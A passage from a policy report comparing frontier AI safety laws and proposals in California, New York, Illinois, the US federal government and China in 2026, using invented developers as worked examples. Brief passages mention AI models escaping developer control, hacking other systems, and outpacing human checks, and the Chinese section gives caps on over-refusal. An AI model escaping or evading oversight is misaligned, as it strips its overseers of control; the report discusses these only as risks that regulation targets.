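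Employees are therefore the main source of evidence that a published account is wrong. SB 53 protects those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. The developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter.

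Suppose a Larkfield biosecurity tester tells the Attorney General that the company hid a bad result, and loses her job a month later. In court, she must show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. Larkfield must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. The company's burden of proof is higher than hers, which helps an employee who cannot see her employer's internal messages. A software engineer on another team who overhears the same facts is not protected by SB 53, because safety is not part of his job. He has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

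### The first year under SB 53

Outsiders can easily see whether a large developer has published a framework and a report for each new model, but it is much harder for them to find out whether the company followed the framework. SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risk and employees' reports from California's public records law, so the most useful evidence from the first year is confidential.

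From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised and combined information each year about the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees. By that date, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and the two classes of developer. The legislature would have to adopt any change. Earlier drafts let the Attorney General rewrite the definitions directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

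Several basic questions about how to apply the law were still open in late 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, says California has to decide, among other things, which companies such policies should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through information about incidents. A company that published a framework with little detail in 2026 would therefore have had little guidance on whether it complied with the law.

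### What New York kept and dropped

SB 53 is a reduced version of an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's requirements for safety protocols and a full shutdown capability before training began, its yearly audits by outside assessors, and its penalties tied to the cost of a model's computing.

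New York's law became weaker in a similar way. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that it would be amended. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The final text in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the earlier article and replaces it with a new one.

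The table compares the two versions. Its details of the earlier version come from the Future of Privacy Forum, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, and Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

| | Version passed in June 2025 | Final text of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for a large developer | More than $100 million spent on computing | More than $500 million in yearly revenue |
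| Harm | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Dangerous models | Ban on releasing a model that poses an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No ban |
| Safety plan | Public version with redactions; Attorney General could see the full text | Public version with redactions; no right to the full text |
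| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The most important loss was the ban on unreasonably risky releases. It would have applied to Larkfield's release even if the company had set its threshold at 60 per cent, because a court would have judged whether the risk was reasonable, regardless of what Larkfield had promised. Hochul's complaint about specificity has some force here, since a developer could not have known in advance what level of risk a court would accept. The final version removes that uncertainty by letting developers set the level themselves.

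The change from computing costs to revenue also delays the main duties for a company like Osier. It would have counted as a large developer under the first version as soon as its computing costs were high enough, but under the final version those duties don't apply until the year after its revenue passes $500 million.

New York requires frameworks to cover the same ten subjects as California does, but in more detail. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' requirements for frameworks identical, but a Californian framework "describes how" the developer approaches the subjects, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles them. The vague sentence about appropriate safeguards would therefore be harder to defend in New York.

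Much will depend on the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new regulator within the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT can adopt rules to implement the Act, a power that no Californian agency has for frameworks. It could therefore define "in detail" without new legislation. It can also consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks. But its rules must implement the Act, whose purpose is transparency, so a ban on releases above a certain level of risk would probably exceed DIGIT's authority.

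Large developers must also register with DIGIT before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. To register, they file a disclosure statement that names their owners and contacts, and pay a share of the office's costs. This resembles a licence, but the Act doesn't let DIGIT refuse a registration because a model is unsafe. The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have until 1 January to use it. A spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register, according to The Paypers, a trade news site. DIGIT must publish the list of companies that have filed, so a company that trains large models but is missing from the list will be easy to notice. This should at least reduce the "null compliance"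 that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* described.

New York will have more officials to examine what companies submit than California's law provides for. Hochul opened a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, which will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review frameworks. The Act gives the centre no right of access to models, so it may depend on the companies' cooperation. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that on 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, so it does less to encourage employees to tell officials what is missing from their companies' submissions.

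### The Illinois audit

Illinois adds a yearly independent audit to the same basic duties. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move from transparency to verification, because regulators would no longer have to rely only on what developers say about themselves.

Accounts of the law give different starting dates. The Paypers writes that it takes effect at the start of 2027 and includes audits, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the same effective date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the framework and the audit in 2028. The text that the legislature sent to the governor, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, shows that these statements are compatible, because different duties have different dates:

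| Duty | Start |
|---|---|
| Disclosure statement filed with the state by large developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Transparency reports, incident reports, ban on false statements, whistleblower protection | No date of their own, so they start with the Act on 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | 1 January 2028 |
| Independent audit | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer, if that is later |

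The requirements take effect on different dates. During 2027, large developers must summarise risk assessments carried out under their safety framework, although Illinois doesn't yet require them to have one. This should matter little in practice, since a company large enough to be covered by the Illinois law will usually already need a framework for California.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. SB 315 prohibits either from having a financial interest in the other, and payment must not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must be competent and have experience working with people who understand frontier model safety. These rules prevent Larkfield from using a subsidiary or offering a bonus for a clean report. Larkfield could still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year, because the Act does not regulate how long an auditor serves.

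The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on frameworks, transparency reports and related disclosures. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, but the Act's text refers to "this Section". The audit therefore doesn't directly cover the separate section on incident reports, but the auditor would still encounter the subject because every framework must explain how the company responds to incidents.

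Larkfield's auditor might read the full framework, including the passages the public cannot see, and ask for the biology test results for every model released that year. Larkfield may insist that the auditor work on its premises, take no notes and sign a confidentiality agreement. If the auditor finds that one model scored 25 per cent, above the 20 per cent threshold, and that Larkfield added no safeguards, the report must describe this as a material deviation and give Larkfield's explanation. It may also recommend changes. The report must assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have any real authority, and the lead auditor must sign it.

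Larkfield then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The Attorney General can use the finding to open a case for breach of the framework. This improves on California, where the same breach might stay unknown unless an employee came forward.

The state may not see everything the auditor saw. SB 315 gives the agency and the Attorney General access to the report on request, but "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted report they hold from the state's freedom of information law, so legislators evidently expected that officials might sometimes have one. But the Act doesn't require the developer to provide it. If Larkfield redacted the 25 per cent as a trade secret, officials would have to dispute the redaction without knowing what it covered.

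If Larkfield had set its threshold at 60 per cent, the auditor would have nothing to report about the release. SB 315 requires the auditor to judge whether the company followed its framework and whether its controls work, but not whether its thresholds are sensible. The Act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without naming any, so auditors will have to decide how closely to examine a test. An auditor could check that Larkfield ran the biology test, but would reveal far more by examining whether it chose volunteers so inexperienced that almost nobody would succeed.

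### Transparency as a method of regulation

The main defence of these laws is that nobody yet knows enough to write better ones. *Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma": if governments act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, serious harm may happen before they act. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. Developers have most of the technical expertise, so they design their own safeguards and disclose the results, while public bodies check their claims. Later laws can then use what both have learned.

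The history of compute thresholds supports this argument. Heim and Koessler advised leaving out the computing used for refinement, and that advice looked dated within a year. A specific biology test written into law in 2024 might have had the same problem. If Larkfield finds a better test, it can add it to its framework and explain the change within 30 days, much faster than most legislatures could amend a statute.

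The approach is weaker on verification. Under SB 53, California can rely on reports and whistleblowers and can sue, but the law doesn't provide for audits or inspections. *Trust but Verify* says that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and that further action should follow SB 53. Its contributors know the subject well, but some have close ties to those affected, which makes their admission that the checks are incomplete more telling. Since working on the report, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the Californian office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

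ARI objects that none of these laws requires safety practices to be adequate to the risks, and perfect checks would not change that. Even if the state could be certain that Larkfield follows its 60 per cent threshold, it would have no power to require a lower one.

Defenders could reply that the evidence will show which thresholds are too high, and that legislators can set a standard then. That is a good reason not to write 20 per cent into a statute today, but a weaker reason to leave out a general duty not to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk, because such a duty doesn't depend on any particular test. The first version of the RAISE Act contained this duty. Courts would have struggled with borderline cases, just as the European Commission may struggle to decide when a developer has mitigated a risk enough. But courts could have applied the duty to a company that knew its model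 gave useful advice on growing a pathogen and released it without safeguards.

Other laws may partly fill the gap, because SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all leave existing legal duties in place. Victims might be able to sue a careless developer for negligence, but usually only after the injury, and these laws concern incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. California's legislators recognised the limits of disclosure. They wrote in SB 53's findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. New York's legislators repeated the sentence, but neither legislature made due care a duty under its new law.

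## The US federal government: executive pressure, a voluntary accord and unpassed bills

Congress lagged behind the states and had passed no statute on frontier AI safety by early December 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes bills and drafts circulating in the Capitol with no consensus on what a final law should contain. Lawmakers were also trying to add limits on chip exports to China to the yearly defence bill, but those limits would not cover how developers test their models.

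Even without a statute on AI, the federal government held back models made by Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026. It used a trade law in Anthropic's case and what looks like informal pressure in OpenAI's.

### Two releases held back in June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks. Officials who had dismissed AI's national security risks for months began to take them seriously. At the start of June President Trump issued the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order, which applied to federal agencies rather than companies, called for a voluntary programme in which the National Security Agency would lead pre-release tests of new models' offensive cyber abilities.

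The administration went much further on 12 June. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. Because a public service cannot easily establish every user's nationality, Anthropic in practice had to withdraw the model from all its customers. The restrictions, which also covered Mythos, lasted until 30 June.

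Export control law lets the department require a licence before sensitive goods, software or technology go abroad. It also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Anthropic could have argued that a customer who queries a model receives only its answers, not the model or the technology behind it. The company would have had difficulty getting a court to hear that argument, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary statute on judicial review of federal agencies. A company has to rely on narrower grounds, such as a claim that the department exceeded its powers or violated the constitution.

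Bullock, who works on AI risk at the Institute for Law & AI, leaves open whether the decision was wise. He objects that officials improvised it using powers designed for other purposes, without giving the company due process. Customers had no say either. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that Legion, a legal software start-up, sued the government over the loss of both models and called the harm to its business "existential".

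The order against Anthropic meets the four tests of a binding obligation. It rested on a statute, it named the company, officials could easily check whether the model was still on sale, and breaching export controls can lead to heavy fines or prison. But it applied only to one company and particular models, so it gave other developers no rule to follow.

The GPT-5.6 case is harder to classify. In late June the White House told OpenAI not to release the model to the public yet. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview, and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. The decision reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Both advise the president, and neither has general power to license software. The reported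 parts of the memo mention no order or statute.

OpenAI would therefore have struggled to challenge the decision, since a court needs an official act to review. OpenAI could have released the model anyway, but that would have been risky because the administration had shown two weeks earlier that it was willing to use export controls. By the test in the first section, this was pressure rather than a binding obligation, although OpenAI may have felt little difference.

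Hashim calls the episode the clearest sign yet that the United States has a licensing regime for frontier models. The description partly fits, because a company needed the government's consent before it could sell its product freely. But a statutory licence would normally also come with published criteria, an application procedure and a right of appeal. If Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, had finished a model that July, it could not have looked up which cyber test the model had to pass or how long a decision would take. Hashim found the lack of standards frustrating but was still glad that the government was acting at all. The delay reportedly served partly to give officials time to finish a system for testing models. Altman said he had told the government that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

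### The White House Accord, clause by clause

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the companies as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It names Greg Brockman as OpenAI's signatory, while AP names Altman. The table uses the accord's wording as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

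| Clause | What each company commits to | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that they do not hack other systems | Which tests to run, and which result is too dangerous |
| Internal team | Empower staff to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | How independent the team must be |
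| External auditor | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls | Who qualifies, how often they assess and whether anyone outside sees the result |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the controls and receive the auditors' reports | What happens if the committee does nothing |
| Shared standards | Meet the other companies to establish standards and best practices | Any deadline or minimum |
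| Future law | Apply the controls whether or not a law requires them | Whether Congress should legislate, beyond a remark that "it may make sense" |

The Accord fails the first test because it creates no legal duty. It also applies only to companies that chose to sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord establishes no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so a federal official would have little information for detecting a breach. Suppose Larkfield signs, and its auditor tells the board committee that the company's monitoring misses half of all attempts to use the model for hacking. If the committee postpones repairs for a year, the Accord doesn't require Larkfield to tell the government or the public, and it provides no penalty for the delay.

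The Accord's clause on auditors could still change what companies do. Most already test their own models, but an outside auditor may notice problems that the developer's staff have missed or prefer not to report. Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028, so for companies covered by that requirement, the Accord mainly means they start part of that work earlier.

### General consumer law and the FTC

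The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could give some of these promises legal force. It enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which applies to most businesses, including AI companies. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. An investigation does not imply that any of them broke the law.

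If Larkfield advertises that independent auditors check its safety controls but has never hired one, the FTC can argue that it deceived its customers. If Larkfield makes no such claim and releases a dangerous model, the case is harder. The FTC would have to show that the practice was unfair, meaning that it was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. Sanctions are also slow, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties if the company disobeys.

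This general law is binding, but, like California's SB 53, it is easiest to enforce against a company that has made a clear promise. It doesn't require a developer to test for biological weapons or to hold back a model that fails.

### What the bills would let the government do

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, produced two of the main proposals. They published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June, and on 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925. Anthropic has also drafted a bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes as an early, private text that the company shared with members of Congress.

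| Proposal | Main mechanism | Who could stop a model, and on what evidence | State laws displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and audits by licensed organisations | No clear power, even if an auditor finds the safeguards inadequate | Laws "specifically regulating" AI development, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | National framework for developers that train models above 10^26 operations | Accounts of the bill describe no such power | New duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
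| Anthropic's draft | Tests, safety plans, incident reports and regular outside evaluation | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request, on evidence of a foreseeable, near-term catastrophe | Some laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

A search of the Accord's clauses and published accounts of these bills found no amount or share that a developer must spend on safety. The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year, but that money would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that would run the Act's audit system.

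Sections 111 and 112 of the Great American AI Act contain the main duties on developers. Section 111 copies parts of SB 53 almost word for word but, unlike the California law, would let the Commerce Department set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of the documents that companies publish. According to Bullock, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that gives only a cursory description of its practices. The department could write rules under section 111 that such a document would fail.

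Section 112 would have auditors judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate. If Larkfield set its biology threshold at 60 per cent, an Illinois auditor would check only that the company kept to it, but a federal auditor could report that the threshold was far too high. CAISI would license the federal auditors, write rules on conflicts of interest and revoke the licences of those who break them. Bullock expects auditors in Illinois to compete by being lenient, because the developers pay them and the state's law does not explicitly empower any agency to write detailed rules.

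CAISI could penalise Larkfield for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but it is much less clear that it could penalise Larkfield for keeping the 60 per cent threshold despite the auditor's criticism. Bullock thinks the agency might try to use its rulemaking power to close this gap, but warns that courts have grown sceptical of agencies that stretch their powers in this way. Trahan's office has signalled that it may fix the problem in a later draft.

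Anthropic's bill includes the clearest power to stop a model but sets conditions on its use. The risk must be foreseeable and near-term, and must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model. Outside evaluators might provide the evidence, and they would have to report any imminent risk of this kind to the department within 72 hours.

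If an evaluator found that Larkfield's model raised untrained volunteers' success rate on the biology test from 5 to 25 per cent, the department could show the judge that the model makes a weapon easier to build. Larkfield would reply that a simulated task is many steps away from an attack that injures 50 people, and that nobody has evidence of a plot. The judge would have to decide whether greater ability alone makes a catastrophe foreseeable in the near term. Baker Botts observes that the incidents AI companies have disclosed caused no harm on this scale. This suggests that the government would rarely use the power, but it doesn't settle how a judge would rule, because the draft concerns future risk.

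Under the draft, the two White House offices that reportedly held back GPT-5.6 in June could not have suspended it, and the Commerce Department would have needed a judge's order to halt Fable 5 that month. Developers would gain a hearing and a published standard, but the government would respond more slowly and lose its freedom to act on lesser dangers, such as a model likely to cause $500 million in damage.

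Anthropic's underlying framework, as Baker Botts describes it, applies to a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. The second condition would cover a company like Osier, the invented start-up with a powerful model and no sales, if it spent enough on AI research. Neither threshold requires a developer to spend money on safety.

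In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have a draft bill that includes a duty of care. Such a duty generally requires a company to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and a court judges its conduct against that of a careful company. A court could therefore find against a developer that fully follows a lax framework, which is not possible under the state laws. Developers may be unsure what counts as reasonable until courts have decided a few cases. A duty of care does not by itself let anyone halt a release, so its effect before any harm occurs depends largely on how much a company fears a later penalty or lawsuit.

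### What Amodei and Altman asked for on 30 November

Two leading developers have asked for firmer rules than the Accord. In June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already called for mandatory tests that go beyond the executive order. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, sets out five principles for federal legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) gives details of each:

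- Developers would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as those of releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would carry out mandatory tests.
- Evaluators would work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable new model to help build its successors.
- The government could block the training or use of a model whose abilities pass set limits without matching progress in safeguards.

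Altman and Brockman published an essay a few hours later. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, they argued for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", because even a well-designed system might become impossible to control.

Amodei's principles are stricter than the draft bill his company had shared by early November. That draft allows a halt only if a catastrophe is imminent, while in his essay Amodei would make permission to train a model depend on the state of its safeguards. The waiting period is also absent from the published description of the draft. It responds to the worry that AI systems that help design better AI systems could improve faster than people can check them. None of the five principles sets a minimum for safety spending, although a developer that had to improve its safeguards before training could proceed might well spend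 more on them.

Anthropic has begun to apply weaker versions of some of these measures voluntarily. It plans to try a 14-day waiting period and has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That helps explain why a company would want a law. Anthropic falls behind its rivals if it waits alone, but a statutory delay would slow them all roughly equally.

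Equal delays can also protect a company that is already near the front. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that Amodei's proposals would revive accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its dominance. Since the rules would apply only to the largest developers, small companies would not bear the direct cost. The accusation is more convincing when the competitor is about to cross the threshold, because it would have to build a compliance department while trying to catch up.

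Other critics think the principles are too weak. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, and Senator Bernie Sanders propose a permanent ban on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human capabilities. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Casar's response to Amodei: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Amodei rejects a full stop, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely if they slow down enough.

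### Attempts to override state law

Much of the argument in Congress concerns preemption, the rule by which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The White House and its allies tried to limit state AI laws well before anyone had proposed a detailed federal replacement. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

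That December, Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC sought comments on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly displace conflicting state rules such as Colorado's AI Act. Colorado had already replaced that law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled on challenges by xAI and the Justice Department.

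None of these measures repealed a state law. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that the president has no authority to do so. He is right that an executive order cannot cancel a state statute. Only an act of Congress, or a valid rule from an agency acting within powers Congress gave it, can override one. The federal government can still sue states and withhold money from them, and a state may decide that defending its law isn't worth the trouble.

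A federal statute could displace state law directly, and small differences in its wording would matter a great deal. The Great American AI Act would displace state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock expects courts to consider a law's effect as well as its wording. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court treated California's ban on selling certain meat as a regulation of slaughterhouses that a federal statute barred the state from imposing. By the same reasoning, a state child-safety law for chatbot operators might be displaced if a company could comply only by retraining its model.

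The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas, but would leave in place general laws, protections for minors and rules for companies that use AI. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version with "floor preemption", which would let state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal one. This could preserve the Illinois audit if the federal audit turned out weaker.

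### One national rule or several state laws

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, argues for one national standard because differing definitions and duties raise costs, especially for small businesses. Its chief economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general. Conflicting rules cost much less in frontier safety, where the rules in California, New York and Illinois share most of their wording and reserve the main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

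A better reason for a national rule is that the federal government has more expertise. It has classified intelligence about foreign hackers and weapons programmes, and its agencies have written detailed technical rules for decades. Bullock considers this expertise decisive for the most serious risks and wants the government to start building up staff now, because it cannot do so in the middle of a crisis. A national rule also need not be weak. OpenAI has proposed that Congress turn recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach Khan (2026) calls "reverse federalism" in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

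Defenders of state laws reply that the states acted while Congress did not. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but opposes broad preemption. He objects to displacing state law for three years because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Bullock similarly argues that if capabilities keep growing, states may want stronger rules in 2028 than anyone would have accepted in 2026, and a federal law could prevent them from acting while Congress is deadlocked again. He would therefore reject the Great American AI Act in its present form, although he considers it the best federal framework so far.

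Floor preemption avoids that objection and keeps the benefit of federal expertise, but it gives up the single standard that industry wants. Someone must also decide which law is more protective. Suppose Congress requires developers to report every dangerous incident within ten days, while a state requires a report within one day but only if someone was injured. Neither is clearly more protective, because the state's rule is faster but covers fewer incidents. A court could let both stand, and a developer would then have to follow both. Amodei now supports a federal minimum that states may exceed, and wants companies that cause harm to remain liable even if they followed the rules.

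### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress meets in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so someone will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. Trahan may do so without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would include floor preemption, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

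Republican support exists but is hard to measure. A new House caucus on AI safety has more than two dozen members, and one of its three chairs is a Republican. Lau and colleagues also report that some incoming Democratic committee leaders are resisting a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

Democrats also lack the numbers to legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, four more than the party will have. If Trump vetoed a bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. If everyone voted, that would be 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry and has encouraged companies to police themselves, but the Accord he signed acknowledges that its audits and controls might one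 day become law.

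## China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

In China, a company has to go to the regulator before it offers a chatbot to the public, whereas an American developer can normally release a model without asking the government first. The American interventions of June 2026 were exceptions. Chinese officials therefore have more direct control over releases than the European Commission or any American state, although they use it mainly to police the content of models' output. South Korean law sets safety duties for the largest models, while Japan and the United Kingdom rely on cooperation.

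### How a Chinese model reaches the public

China's main rules are in the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect that August. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, whether through an app or a programming interface.

Yunhe, a hypothetical Chinese company, has trained a large model and wants to release it to the public as a chatbot. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning services that could sway what many people think or do. A general chatbot can discuss politics with millions of users, so Yunhe almost certainly has to comply. It would submit the assessment to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC),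 the internet regulator (Library of Congress, 2023). An earlier draft of the article would have required the assessment from every public generative AI service.

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, explains how to carry out the assessment. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard built on that document, took effect in November 2025 and keeps the same pass marks for training data and the model's answers. The table shows what those pass marks mean for Yunhe, with sample sizes and refusal tests from the 2024 document.

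| What Yunhe checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Most failures allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96 per cent acceptable | 160 items |
| Training data, by software | 10 per cent of all data | 98 per cent acceptable | 2 in every 100 items |
| The model's answers | 1,000 test questions | 90 per cent acceptable | 100 answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95 per cent | 15 answered |
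| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5 per cent | 15 refused |

Yunhe must also sample each website or other source before collecting data from it, and reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The requirement in the last row of the table prevents the company from passing by refusing all sensitive questions. The questions used to test this must cover subjects including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs".

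Under the 2024 document, Yunhe can run the tests itself or hire an outside body. It marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, and senior managers, including those responsible for security and legal matters, sign the report. Failing a requirement doesn't automatically lead to rejection. Yunhe can argue that a different safeguard works equally well, or explain how it will comply later. TC260 does not specify how many failures are too many, so the officials who read the report decide.

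The Interim Measures list no grounds for rejecting a filing, set no deadline for officials and provide no appeal. In practice, the CAC can keep a service off the market by not accepting its filing, because the authorities treat an unfiled public model as a violation. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of Chinese AI governance in 2025, describes a national campaign that year whose first stage targeted unfiled models. Penalties across the country mostly concerned unsafe content and missing filings. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) calls the system a licensing regime. The label fits better here than it did for the White House's intervention over GPT-5.6, because Yunhe can look up the tests before it applies.

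The authorities keep their power after launch. If the chatbot produces illegal content, Yunhe must stop it, correct the problem by retraining the model or other means, and report to the authorities. Inspectors can demand an explanation of the training data, the labelling rules and how the algorithm works. If Yunhe breaks the Measures, officials can use the penalties in China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. If those laws provide no penalty, officials can order a correction and, if Yunhe refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service. They can also have a foreign service blocked. The Measures therefore meet all four tests of a binding obligation.

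A search of the Interim Measures, the 2024 document and the numbered requirements of the 2025 standard found no amount or share that a provider must spend on safety. The closest rule requires a provider to have monitoring personnel in numbers "appropriate to the scale of the service". Yunhe must hire more of them as its chatbot grows, but the standard sets no ratio. Their duties include following national policy and handling complaints as well as improving the model's safety.

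### What the Chinese tests leave out

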